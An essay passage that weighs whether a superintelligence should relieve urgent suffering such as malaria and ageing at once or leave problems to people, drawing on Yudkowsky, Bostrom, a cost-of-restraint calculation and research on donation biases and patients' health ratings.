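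Yudkowsky suggests in *Free to Optimize* that a superintelligence could help in the way good laws do. It could improve the rules by which the world works, keep them stable and simple enough to understand, and let people do the rest. People were able to learn how gravity works and build planes that fly because gravity has no exceptions. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that he would expect a beneficial superintelligence to set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and eventually vanish.

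Such an AI could help the patients much more than the word "restraint" suggests. One of the improved rules might be that human bodies no longer develop the disease. The researchers would suddenly have no need to cure it, but the AI would not go on to solve their next problem. It would be like the AI that hands over a million dollars and leaves. Yudkowsky wants to avoid an AI that keeps watching people and adjusting each person's outcomes.

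A commenter doubted that the rules people want could be as simple as gravity. A rule against cruelty, for instance, has to cover thousands of ways of being cruel, and applying it would probably take an intelligent being, which would bring back the god Yudkowsky wanted to get rid of. Yudkowsky replied that people can often predict what a judge will decide because they and the judge think in similar ways, so a rule may be easy for people to understand even if it would be very hard to write as a law of physics. He did not claim that present legal systems are this easy to understand, since no single person can know all the regulations.

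Yudkowsky says that the disappearing superintelligence is only his guess, and that he must not program it into the AI. Humankind might want something else on reflection. He attributes the guess to his strong individualism and to his most painful memories, which are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. Someone whose worst memories were of getting no help might imagine a very different superintelligence.

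He adds that people tend to be happier when they steer their own lives and do their own interesting work. But this claim is about people as they are now, when most have to work for a living. We can't infer from it whether they would still want to work if they no longer needed to and had thought about it for fifty years.

### What would be left to do

Bostrom goes further into that question in *Deep Utopia* than Yudkowsky does. He calls a world "post-instrumental" if nobody's efforts are needed for any practical purpose. He compares the people in it to a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure it was chasing and has never thought about what to do with it. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares needs like earning money and brushing our teeth to an insect's hard outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He asks whether people would keep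 any shape without those needs or turn into contented blobs.

According to Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom regards the end of paid work as a fairly superficial problem, because a society could teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. It is harder to see what people should do if machines make hobbies pointless too. Tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept, and an AI could edit your brain so that you knew Italian in the morning. You could still go to the gym or an evening class, but only because you enjoyed it.

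Bostrom then asks what could make such a life good. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, then adds the enjoyment of beauty, the understanding of truths, and what he calls artificial purpose. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole, and they could carry it there by hand, but they have adopted a goal that rules this out. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves goals that rule out asking the AI for help.

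If activities like climbing, racing and chess give people enough meaning, nobody needs to stay ill and the AI has no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky thinks they are not enough. He objects that the people of the Culture play very complicated games that have no lasting consequences and do not become part of anyone's life story. He is just as dismissive of minor roles that a Mind invents to give people meaning when it could do the job better itself.

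Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* raises a further doubt about whether sport would survive. Suppose scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could predict exactly how much you could lift after a year. A few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect programme, and one of them would lose the championship because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. The reviewer doesn't find this very exciting. He prefers Bostrom's idea, mentioned almost in passing, that people might go to areas where utopia is suspended. If you fell into a crevasse there, no AI would save you. This leaves open what should happen if you lay dying at the bottom and shouted that you had changed your mind.

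Bostrom has some better answers than golf. If you care about a friend who wants you to do something yourself, nobody else can do it for you, however capable they are. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech. The couple would be disappointed to learn that an AI had written it, even if it was very good. Traditions can work the same way, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not really be keeping up its traditions. In an interview with Johnathan Bi (2025), Bostrom says much the same about parents. A robot might do everything a parent does, and do it better, but the child would have lost the relationship with that particular person.

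These purposes are real, and people can have them without anyone suffering. People would still have them if the AI cured every disease on its first day, so they are a good reply to the fear that a solved world would be empty, and an argument against restraint in medicine. They still require some restraint, because the AI would have to let people choose their friends, keep their promises and decide how to live together, even when it could arrange these things more efficiently.

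Bostrom also suggests to Bi that people with very long lives might want to save some of the great questions, like bottles from a good year of champagne, rather than learn all the answers at once. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he says. A person can ask for this kind of restraint for herself alone. A mathematician, for example, can ask the AI not to tell her a proof while it tells everyone else. But if she wants to be the first person to find the proof, the AI must not tell anybody, and a chemist who needs the theorem has to wait until she finds it.

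Even if the AI kept quiet, she would know that it could produce the proof in a second. The problem would be an artificial challenge, rather like a golf course. Holding back can give people challenges, but it cannot easily restore their knowledge that they are needed, unless the AI is prepared to let things go wrong. Some religious people believe that God could do their work better than they can but has left it to them, and they find it no less meaningful for that. So a task may still be worth doing when someone more capable has stood aside, though probably not everyone would feel that way.

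Philosophers disagree about how much people would lose. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines made all human effort redundant, nobody's life could meet that condition. Bostrom develops a theory on which it can be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in a solved world could do better than we can. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but objects that Bostrom neither defends it systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against other gains. Defenders of restraint need to explain how to weigh these just as much, because even if Metz is right, it does not follow that a meaningful career for one researcher is worth a year of someone else's pain. Bostrom tells Greenberg that getting rid of all the bad things in life would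 possibly be reason enough to want a solved world.

### Making the best of necessity

People may value struggle only because they have never been able to avoid it. Someone who has to walk ten miles to work every day will be happier if they come to think that walking builds character. *Book review* similarly describes the values that Bostrom tries to satisfy as mostly adaptations to recent conditions. If admiration for hard work arose in this way, people who reflected on its origins might well stop admiring hard work.

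People's reactions when life became easier give some support for this. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockayne, where there was plenty to eat and nobody had to work. Children in rich countries no longer work in factories and old people retire, and hardly anybody thinks their lives have lost their meaning because of it. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people would barely need to work. Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps a quarter less than they did. He thinks the drop is smaller than Keynes predicted because people have mostly used their extra wealth to buy more, often to keep up with the neighbours, and not because they love work.

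A defender of restraint can reply that a value is not mistaken just because it arose from necessity. Compassion probably also became common because people needed each other to survive, and few would conclude that we should stop caring about the sick. If necessity discredited the love of difficulty, it would also discredit much of the argument from suffering. It seems fairer to judge a value by what people do when they have an alternative. Climbers still go up mountains on foot, even though they know helicopters exist. Astral Codex Ten points out that a helicopter ride to the top of Everest does not count as climbing it.

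Bostrom expects that some people who look down on pure pleasure would change their minds if they tried the kind that advanced technology could provide. They might, but it would be hard to know what their change of mind showed. People who try heroin often want more of it, and we do not usually take this as proof that they have understood something about life. If the AI changed someone's brain so that they no longer cared about doing things themselves, it would remove that desire without giving them any reason to think it mistaken.

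The climbers are weaker evidence for restraint than they seem, because they chose their mountain, they can go home whenever they want, and nobody who is ill depends on their reaching the top. Coal mining was also difficult and dangerous, but very few miners chose to go back to it after they retired.

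## The view that urgent harms should be relieved and other problems left to people

The examples of the climbers and the miners suggest that people might want a superintelligence to take over coal mining but leave mountain climbing to them. On this view, the arguments from suffering and from agency are both sound but mostly concern different problems, so the AI should cure the disease tonight and let mathematicians keep looking for their proofs.

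An example from Arbital illustrates this division. A man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so nobody can work out which topping he likes best. A helper could let him pick his own topping and mainly make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. If people are starving, the helper can give them pizza with a topping they currently like, without waiting for all their wishes to become consistent.

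With pizza, everyone can tell poison from mushrooms. It is harder to say which of the two ageing resembles, or a broken heart.

### First aid

Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to satisfice, or settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one. He compares this to emergency first aid. Someone who stops the bleeding after a road accident helps the victim a great deal without going on to choose the victim's career.

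He also sees a practical advantage. An AI following CEV has to predict the wishes of billions of people, and its predictions will never be perfect. They don't need to be if people want only a limited set of emergency measures. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would, on reflection, agree to some measure, without knowing what any particular person would say, and he thinks that might be enough to act on. He guesses that people's wishes are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious, so the AI should find it easier to establish that people want an end to malaria than what they want from art.

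But a need can be urgent without being obvious. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school among the present practices that may one day horrify people. If he is right about either, there is already an emergency that most people don't see. To find it, the AI would have to extrapolate people's wishes further than the obvious cases require, which would make its predictions less certain.

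First aid deals with emergencies that already exist. To prevent new ones, the AI could use the improved laws of nature that *Free to Optimize* describes and Yudkowsky's 2004 paper calls background rules. For example, a rule that the malaria parasite cannot survive in human blood would protect every child without the AI having to watch any of them. Yudkowsky would not build such rules in from the start, partly because people might find them hard to remove later.

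### Samantha Atkins's question

Samantha Atkins, whose question Yudkowsky printed in his paper, called stopping humanity from destroying itself a wonderful goal. But she objected that the AI would be an alien gift that fixed what people could not, when they might instead grow capable of taking care of their own problems. She asked why humanity should not improve itself, using each improvement to make the next.

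He replied that people could give the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute, as his organisation was then called, and to its donors. Since they were human beings who intended the AI to fix things, he would call this humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level".

This does not really answer Atkins. If a few people build a machine that fixes everything, the other billions do not become more capable. Similarly, if a girl does her brother's algebra homework, the family has solved its own problem, but the boy hasn't learned any algebra.

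Yudkowsky also gave a better answer: people would not have to live in CEV's care forever. It would give them time to grow up. A child with malaria or a country at war can't do much growing up, so some help may have to come first. He expects people to gradually come to choose, without any extrapolation, what they would want on reflection. They could then decide things by direct vote.

The breathing space would end only if people used it to grow. *Free to Optimize* describes parents whose children never become strong, and those parents presumably also meant to help only until their children were older.

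Yudkowsky would therefore keep the AI out of people's arguments. He guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. If they always asked the AI, it might one day reply that asking it was the only method they knew. He wants an AI that will "shut up and help". A patient might reasonably object to this silence. If the AI cured malaria but left her illness to human researchers, she would want to know why, and under this plan nobody would tell her.

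His one piece of advice to humanity for the time after superintelligence arrives is "Take it sloooow." He gave it in an exchange about whether people should be able to affect one another without consent. He had once wanted to rule this out completely, but he came to think that doing so would destroy a lot of human nature, including parts worth having, and he became more cautious about such changes. He does not mean that the AI should be slow about malaria. An AI could follow both pieces of advice by eliminating a parasite in one night and letting people take centuries to decide whether they still want to feel jealous.

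In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares wrote on the If Anyone Builds It website that the AI need not solve all the problems in human life, only enough of them that the result is unlikely to be catastrophically bad. This may require even less of the AI than relieving urgent harms would, because one remaining rare disease would be a catastrophe only for those who have it and the people who love them. The statement also covers only what the AI may leave undone, and people might still want it to do more.

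### Malaria, a theorem and a breakup

In *Higher Purpose*, an essay about what altruists would do if nobody needed rescuing, Yudkowsky (2009) offers a test for telling these problems apart. He would have a superintelligence fix the problems that are more important to fix immediately than to fix by our own efforts. He describes this as the AI's purpose, not necessarily the rule it would use to decide. He does not explain how to weigh fixing a problem immediately against fixing it ourselves.

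Malaria is an easy case for helping quickly. A child who has it may die within days. She gains nothing from struggling with the disease, and she is too young to have agreed to wait. Her parents would not care whether the medicine came from a person or a machine. Malaria researchers might care a little, but presumably many of them took up the work because of children like her.

Deciding to leave an unsolved mathematical problem to people is nearly as easy as deciding to relieve an urgent harm. An open question about prime numbers causes nobody pain, and the people waiting for the answer are mostly the ones who enjoy looking for it.

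Grief after a breakup is a harder case. It can hurt more than many illnesses, so severity alone can't explain why people might hesitate to let an AI remove it. The AI could make a grieving man's former partner come back, but that would override her wishes. It could edit his brain so that he stopped caring, but he might not want to be someone who could lose her and feel fine the next day. He wants the pain to stop, but he would be ashamed if it stopped at once. In time he will probably recover with his friends' help, and he may learn something about himself that he needed to know.

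If a grieving man is about to kill himself, he needs help that night, and it hardly matters who gives it. A week later, the same grief may be something for him to deal with himself. A friend who telephoned every evening could notice that change better than a few simple rules of nature, which could not track it at all. So some emergency help requires close attention to one person's life, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid by using background rules.

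Better information could also change which problems people want relieved and which they want left to them. Someone who knew how most people feel a year after a breakup might be more willing to leave grief alone. Someone who had spent a month on a dementia ward might see ageing as more urgent. Idealized people could therefore accept the test in *Higher Purpose* and still disagree with present people about which problems pass it.

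### Ageing

Yudkowsky gives ageing as his example of a background rule he would change. People now grow weaker and sicker over time, slowly lose neurons, and die, which he calls the opposite of what he would prefer. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he adds that anyone who calls his quiet superintelligence a god ruling over people must, to be fair, also call ageing and death a malevolent god.

He doesn't explain his principle for including ageing on the list. The principle can't be only that ageing affects everyone, because everyone also has to practise to play the violin well, and many people would want to keep that rule. Nor can it be only that ageing kills, because gravity kills people who fall off mountains, and climbers would not want an AI to abolish it.

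The best explanation probably involves agency. Practice gives people control over how well they play, and gravity gives climbers a use for their skill. But people can do little about ageing, and it gradually takes away their ability to do anything else. A woman who loses her memory at eighty can't prove theorems or climb, and she may be unable to keep up a quarrel with her brother. An AI that ended ageing would remove few of the ways people's choices shape their lives and preserve many more.

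A defender of struggle who wants people to steer their own lives therefore has good reason to accept this change. Scientists who study ageing do affect how soon somebody defeats it, but if he wanted the AI to hold back for that reason, he would be asking everyone else to grow old for the scientists' sake. The patients' objection would then apply to nearly everyone alive.

He may still refuse for other reasons, such as thinking that a life needs an end to give it shape, or that the old should make room for the young. But these are also reasons for human researchers not to cure ageing, so they don't support leaving the problem to people. They also don't give him much right to make others grow old. The AI could let each person choose, though he might fairly reply that he would then grow old among friends who stayed young, which isn't the life he wanted to keep.

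People might also still disagree about ageing after long reflection. Yudkowsky would have the AI wait and leave the options open when nobody can predict what humankind will decide. He would also require more agreement for making something happen than for preventing it. A twenty-year-old would lose little if the AI waited twenty years, but a woman of eighty-five would almost certainly die in that time.

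### What a year of restraint would cost

A rough calculation shows how much people would have to value solving their own problems. It is only an illustration, with deliberately simple assumptions. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. Suppose that the AI could prevent all of them, and that each death costs the person 30 years of life. A year of restraint would then cost

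62 million × 30 ≈ 1.9 billion years of life.

This comes to 0.23 years, or twelve weeks, for each of about 8.2 billion people. Restraint would be worthwhile only if the average person valued a year in which people dealt with these problems themselves at least as much as 1.23 years in which the AI did. Twelve weeks is about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Some people might think it reasonable to give up that much time to live in a world where they were still needed.

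But the loss of twelve weeks is an average. About one person in 132 would lose 30 years, and the others would lose nothing that year. Those who died would not be there to enjoy the sense of purpose that came from that year's human effort. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would get the same year of human effort at a much lower risk of death than the old and the sick.

The 30 years are a guess. Many people who die are old and have several illnesses, so curing the one that killed them might give them only a few more years. If the AI also ended ageing, each death would take away far more years of life.

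| Years of life each death costs | Total cost of one year's restraint | Cost per living person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 billion years | 4 weeks |
| 30 | 1.9 billion years | 12 weeks |
| 132 | 8.2 billion years | 1 year |
| 1,400 | 87 billion years | 10.6 years |

If each death took away 132 years of life, people would have to value a year of restraint as much as two years without it. With the 1,400-year lives Bostrom imagines, they would have to value it as much as more than eleven. Bostrom assumes in his own model that one person in forty dies each year, about three times the present rate, so the loss there is even greater. Someone willing to give up twelve weeks could easily refuse to give up ten years. So the more an AI could do for people's health, the harder it is to justify leaving their health to human researchers.

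The same calculation favours leaving the theorem for people to prove. If nobody dies for lack of a proof, holding back shortens no lives, and even a slight wish among people to find the proof themselves is enough to justify it.

Now suppose that the proof would help chemists to make a drug, and that having the drug a year earlier would save 1,000 people, who would each live another 30 years. Waiting a year would lose 30,000 years of life, which is only about two minutes for each living person. But most people don't care who proves the theorem. If only 10,000 mathematicians care, each would have to value the search at three years of life to justify the wait, and probably few would.

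The two-minute figure is misleading in another way. Suppose that everyone on Earth did enjoy following the search, and valued it at three minutes of life. The calculation would then favour letting 1,000 people die for it. Many people would find this unacceptable, because each of the thousand loses so much more than anyone else gains. Adding up years of life shows how much life is lost through restraint, but people also have to decide whether it is fair to make a few of them bear that loss.

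### If almost every problem harms someone

The drug raises what may be the most serious objection from supporters of rapid help. Almost every problem harms someone. Damp houses make people ill, dull schools waste years of children's lives, and a late train can make a man miss his father's last hour. If the AI may step in wherever somebody suffers, it will step in nearly everywhere and leave people little to do. Limiting the AI to severe suffering may not help much, because leaving even the theorem to people could lead to deaths.

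A supporter of the division can reply that the AI could often relieve the harm without solving the problem. It could give the chemists the drug and keep quiet about the theorem. It could make human blood deadly to the malaria parasite and let biologists find out how this works.

This reply works well for mathematics and much of science, but less well for politics. Suppose two villages quarrel over a river. The AI could provide more water, but the villagers upstream may really be angry that nobody has listened to them for thirty years. The AI could hardly relieve that harm without settling the quarrel, and if it settled every such quarrel, it would be governing the villages. Anyone who wants the AI to leave politics to people has to accept that people will sometimes handle it badly and that others will suffer as a result. Yudkowsky seems prepared to accept some of this, since he thinks people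 should not lightly give up their power to affect one another without consent.

### What the rescuers would lose

Defenders of restraint can object that an AI that relieved all great harms would leave people with only the challenges that mattered least. If the AI gives the chemists their drug, the mathematician can still work on her theorem, but no patient needs her to prove it any more. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman, who is himself filled with dread about AI, quotes Bill Gates on this worry. Gates, who has given much of his fortune to fighting disease, asks what purpose humans would have if they solved problems like hunger and disease and the world kept getting more peaceful.

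In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky takes seriously the worry that altruists would be unhappy with no one left to rescue, because altruism is one of the things he wants to save. He notes that people with a purpose in life report being happier, and he thinks it would be a little sad to change them so that they no longer needed to care about anything outside themselves. But he considers the altruists' unhappiness small compared with that of a mother watching her child die. He imagines an altruist who would rather step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself occupied.

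He also says that altruists would still have their friends and families to care about, and ideals such as truth, art and freedom. They would lose only the problems so urgent that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine solves them. An AI that followed his test would leave people the problems for which their own efforts mattered more than speed. One commenter on the essay wrote that she enjoys serving others but doesn't need to rescue them. Her example was singing something simple, acceptably, and giving one other person a moment's pleasure.

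That would probably not satisfy someone who hoped to do something of great importance, and Yudkowsky does not claim it would. He advises anyone who wants to remember having saved a life to save one now, while people still need saving.

Another commenter quoted Greg Egan's story "Border Guards", in which a speaker looking back on the end of human misery admits that there would never be another Gandhi or Mandela, and that this was a kind of loss. The speaker adds that some great leaders might even have let the misery continue to provide a setting for heroism, but that the down-trodden had better things to do. A doctor who sits up all night with a sick child is trying to make her well enough not to need him. If he would rather she stayed ill so that he could go on being needed, he has stopped caring about her recovery, which is what made his work important.

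## Does learning more about suffering make people want faster relief?

Supporters of rapid help expect that most people would want faster relief if they knew suffering as closely as a doctor who sits up all night with a sick child. No experiment can test this directly, because nobody can be told everything about the world's suffering. Researchers have instead given people small amounts of information and watched what they did, or asked people with an illness how bad it is. The results support rapid help less than one might expect, and some of the best-known results may be wrong.

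### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Migrating waterfowl sometimes land in ponds of waste oil and die. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls how much their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to cover such ponds. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, some 20,000, and some 200,000.

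| Birds saved | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The number of birds made no statistically significant difference. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test and later wrote that the result surprised him.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers left out 29% of the responses, mostly from people who gave no figure or objected to the question. Exxon paid for the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable, because the government could use them to calculate damages. Even 200,000 birds were less than 2% of the population, so shoppers may have heard all three numbers as "a few". Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, points out that each shopper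 saw only one number, whereas people buying things can usually compare alternatives. He cites a later experiment in which people who could compare different levels responded more to scale. An idealized person would see all the alternatives, so some of the insensitivity to scale would probably disappear.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others offer a different explanation, that people become numb as the numbers rise. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which each further life saved matters less to people than the one before, and they care more about the proportion of victims saved than about the number. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) give the example of saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Slovic and his co-authors reported in 1997 that people preferred the first. People who think like this might be quite keen on an AI that cured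 everybody with a disease, because it would save all of them. They also might not mind if it cured a thousand diseases and left one to the researchers.

Suppose one of the shoppers hears about the other two groups. She can see that something is wrong with the answers, but not how to correct it. She could stick to four cents a bird and pay $8,000 for 200,000 birds, or stick to $88 for 200,000 birds and pay 88 cents for 2,000. Either would be consistent. She might also decide that she had never been pricing birds and had only wanted to give a reasonable sum to a good cause. Anyone who expects idealization to raise her concern has to explain why she would choose the $8,000.

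### One girl and three million children

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied how people respond to being told about this kind of inconsistency. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children for a food crisis in Africa. Half received a letter with a photograph and a short description of one little girl. The others received statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Some people in each group first read a brief lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to a specific person in trouble than to statistics.

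In another experiment, with 165 people, some participants first did arithmetic problems, and others wrote down what they felt when they heard words like "baby". No one was given a lesson.

| What people did before reading the letter | Average gift, one girl | Average gift, statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Read no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
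| Did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less than half as much to the girl. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. People who had done arithmetic also gave less to the girl than people who had written about their feelings, and no more in response to the statistics. In a third experiment, people who saw only the girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who also saw the statistics gave $1.43. Those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14. The researchers write that insight, in this situation, seems to make people more callous.

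Small and colleagues tested whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving too much to individuals. In a study of 99 more people, they told half that donors give more to individuals and the other half that donors give less in response to statistics. The wording made no significant difference.

If these results are right, they are a problem for supporters of rapid help. An idealized person would have learned both the lesson and the statistics, and so might care less about the one patient they visit without caring more about the patients they have never met.

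But the lesson was about donors, not hunger. People who read it did not report significantly less sympathy than those who had not, so they may have felt much the same but trusted the feeling less. The statistics may also have discouraged people because five dollars makes very little difference to three million children. The researchers doubt that this explains all their results, because doing arithmetic about moving objects should not make a donation seem more futile. If it explains some of them, though, we can learn little from those results about what people would want from a superintelligence, which could feed all three million. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* makes the related point that knowing about people we cannot help is not a good reason to stop helping those we can.

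Thinking harder can also make some people more generous. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which participants decided who deserved subsidised treatment for AIDS. When participants were distracted by another task, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients whom they blamed for catching the disease. Without the distraction, liberals helped these patients as much as the others, while conservatives still gave them less.

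### When other researchers tried it

The findings about the girl may not be real. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat and extend the experiment and found no evidence that people give more to an identified victim. The choice of letter accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original experiment with the lesson, but practically none in the new one, where the 95% confidence interval went no higher than 0.3%.

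Other attempts have also failed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a child's picture or story made people feel more but did not make them willing to donate more. In one experiment, people offered less after a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer than after a description of the hospital's work.

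If the girl's picture never raised donations, there was no extra generosity for the lesson to remove, and the claim that insight makes people callous loses most of its support. But supporters of rapid help still need evidence that learning about the millions makes people care more about them, and nothing that Small and her colleagues tried had that effect, even in the original results.

There is some evidence of concern increasing. In the experiments on unit asking, some participants first said what they would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. They offered more for the group than people who answered only the second question, although they did not report stronger feelings. They may have worked out that ten children need more than one child does. But they had learned no new facts about the children. Their offers rose because they answered the one-child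 question first, so the result is weak evidence of what they would want after learning everything.

*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) found that such effects also depend on how people make the choice. Across ten studies, 9,187 participants judged a medical project by itself, compared two projects, or chose one of the two. Some features, such as the proportion of patients a project would save, were easier to judge than others when people saw only one project. An AI that asked idealized people about one disease at a time might therefore get different answers from one that showed them every disease at once. The second method seems closer to asking fully informed people, but it would be strange if the patients' fate depended on how the question was presented.

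### Asking people who are ill

Patients have had much longer to learn what illness is like than anyone in these experiments. A healthy person who wants to know how ten years of a disease feels could reasonably ask someone who has had it that long.

Health economists do something like this when they ask people to rate a state of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. They can ask people in that state or members of the public imagining it, according to ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014). The public usually gives the lower rating, according to the *Summary & General Discussion* of a Leiden University thesis. The gap is part of what researchers call the disability paradox, in which many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good and others find this hard to believe.

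The effect on people's wishes could be large. Suppose that healthy people rate life with a certain kind of paralysis at 0.6, while people who live with it rate it at 0.8. (These figures are invented.) On the public's rating, curing somebody for ten years is worth

10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 years of full health,

but on the patients' rating it is worth only two. If the same person has a heart attack and the AI saves them for another ten years with the paralysis, the public's rating makes this worth six years of full health and the patients' rating makes it worth eight. Healthy people who came to agree with the patients would therefore see half as much good in a cure for paralysis, and a third more in saving paralysed people's lives.

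Whether they *should* come to agree with the patients depends on why the ratings differ.

Patients may adapt. A woman who can no longer walk might learn to cook sitting down, join a choir and, after a few years, think about her legs mostly when she comes to a flight of stairs. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003), discussed in Brazier's *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* (2005), give the example of a woman with multiple sclerosis who finds that small daily frustrations bother her less than they used to. If her life really has become better, then healthy people who imagine only the first terrible month are making a mistake that idealization would correct.

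But people also adapt by giving up hope. Someone who has been hungry since childhood may say he is content with one meal a day because he has learned not to want two. Few of us would conclude that he wouldn't benefit from a second. Surveys do not easily distinguish people who have stopped suffering from people who have stopped expecting anything better, because both may give the same rating. An AI that could examine people's minds closely might be better at telling them apart, but it would still have to decide whether to count the wishes the man has now or those he would have had if he had grown up with enough to eat.

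Adapting takes time, too. The woman in the choir can describe what paralysis is like in the fifth year, but a man who broke his back last week still has those years ahead of him. Even if he will eventually be happy too, a quick cure would spare him the years it takes to adapt.

Another possibility is that patients and healthy people use the scale differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues point out in *It must be awful for them* that people rating an illness have to decide what the numbers mean as well as how bad the illness is. They found that the raters' own health relative to the condition influenced their ratings. A healthy person may rate a bad back 0.5 because the worst thing that comes to mind is a broken leg, while a patient who has shared a ward with dying people may rate it 0.8, even though both think it is equally bad. Learning what the patient knows would then change the healthy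 person's numbers without changing what they wanted the AI to do.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about something that means the same to everyone. Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients over 80 to consider giving up months of life rather than points on a scale, and most would not give up many. So differences in how people use numbers probably do not explain everything.

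The last possibility is that healthy people are wrong about what illness is like. When asked about paralysis, they think about the wheelchair and forget that the person in it also has dinner with friends, reads the newspaper and argues with their sister. If so, learning more about a condition would clearly make it look less urgent, and a supporter of rapid help should accept this as readily as the cases where learning more makes a condition look more urgent.

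It still wouldn't follow that anybody should wait for the cure. The woman in the choir may rate her life at 0.8 and ask for the cure tonight, because she would like the other 0.2 as well. Her rating measures how bad she thinks it is to be paralysed, not how much she would give up so that human researchers could be the ones to cure her. I suspect that people in her position would often not give up much for that.

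### Severe pain and depression

People do not seem to adapt equally well to everything. ISPOR reports that the gap between patients' and the public's ratings of health depends on the health problem. *Self-valuation and societal valuations of health state differ with disease severity* (2004), which covers chronic and disabling conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and stroke, reports that the gap also depends on severity. According to the paper, the public's ratings may misrepresent how much patients improve or decline.

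Severe pain and depression are the conditions I would most expect healthy people to underestimate rather than overestimate. People can go most of the day without thinking about a missing finger, but severe pain is very hard to ignore. The choir helped the woman who lost the use of her legs, but somebody with severe depression may no longer enjoy singing. Healthy people may also underrate depression because they have all been sad and assume it is more of the same. These are reasons to expect an exception, but they don't prove that there is one.

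People with the worst conditions are the least likely to answer a survey, because some are in too much pain, some are too confused, and some have died. Averages from those who do answer may therefore make severe illness look easier to live with than it is.

If this is right, people who knew more would want the AI to deal with problems in a different order. They might give cluster headaches and severe depression higher priority, and deafness lower priority. They would still want an AI to relieve the worst suffering quickly, perhaps more than they do now.

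### Five dollars and a few minutes

Recent research has not gone much further. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, revisited biases in charitable giving that other researchers had reported in 2011, and again found that people prefer to help their own group. This preference need not come from ignorance. Someone may know that a child abroad suffers as much as a child next door and still want the child next door helped first. Learning more about the child abroad might or might not change that.

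*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compares donation appeals written by people with appeals written by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and reports that the models' appeals work better. People who give more after reading a better appeal have not necessarily learned more about suffering, since they may have read the same facts presented more skilfully. An AI could probably write appeals that led people to demand rapid help, or different ones that led them to choose restraint. Supporters of idealization therefore have to separate what people would want because they knew more from what they would want because they had been persuaded, and a rise in donations is not enough to tell the two apart.

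Experiments like these can show whether a particular piece of information, given in a particular way, changes what people do next. They are good evidence that concern doesn't rise automatically with knowledge, since people who saw the statistics about Malawi as well as the girl gave no more than those who saw only the girl. But a person who reads one page about hunger is still much closer to an ordinary shopper than to the person Yudkowsky imagines after another fifty years of growing up. They haven't lived with anyone who is hungry, or had time to change their mind twice. A short lesson might even lower concern at first and raise it later, once people stopped distrusting their own feelings.

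The donors were also deciding how much of their own money to keep. Someone who keeps four of the five dollars may care a great deal about the children and still want the money for something else. A safe superintelligence could cure the disease without them paying anything, so even fairly weak concern might be enough to make them ask for it.

A more useful experiment would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign healthy volunteers to spend six months either helping on a hospital ward or working in a laboratory that was looking for a cure. Before and after, they could ask both groups whether they would rather have a safe AI release the cure now or leave it to the scientists for ten years. They would have to ask again a year later, because some volunteers' earlier answers might reflect grief over a patient who had just died. This experiment would ask about the choice directly, though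 it would cover only one disease and half a year.

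## Does the wish to do things oneself survive better information?

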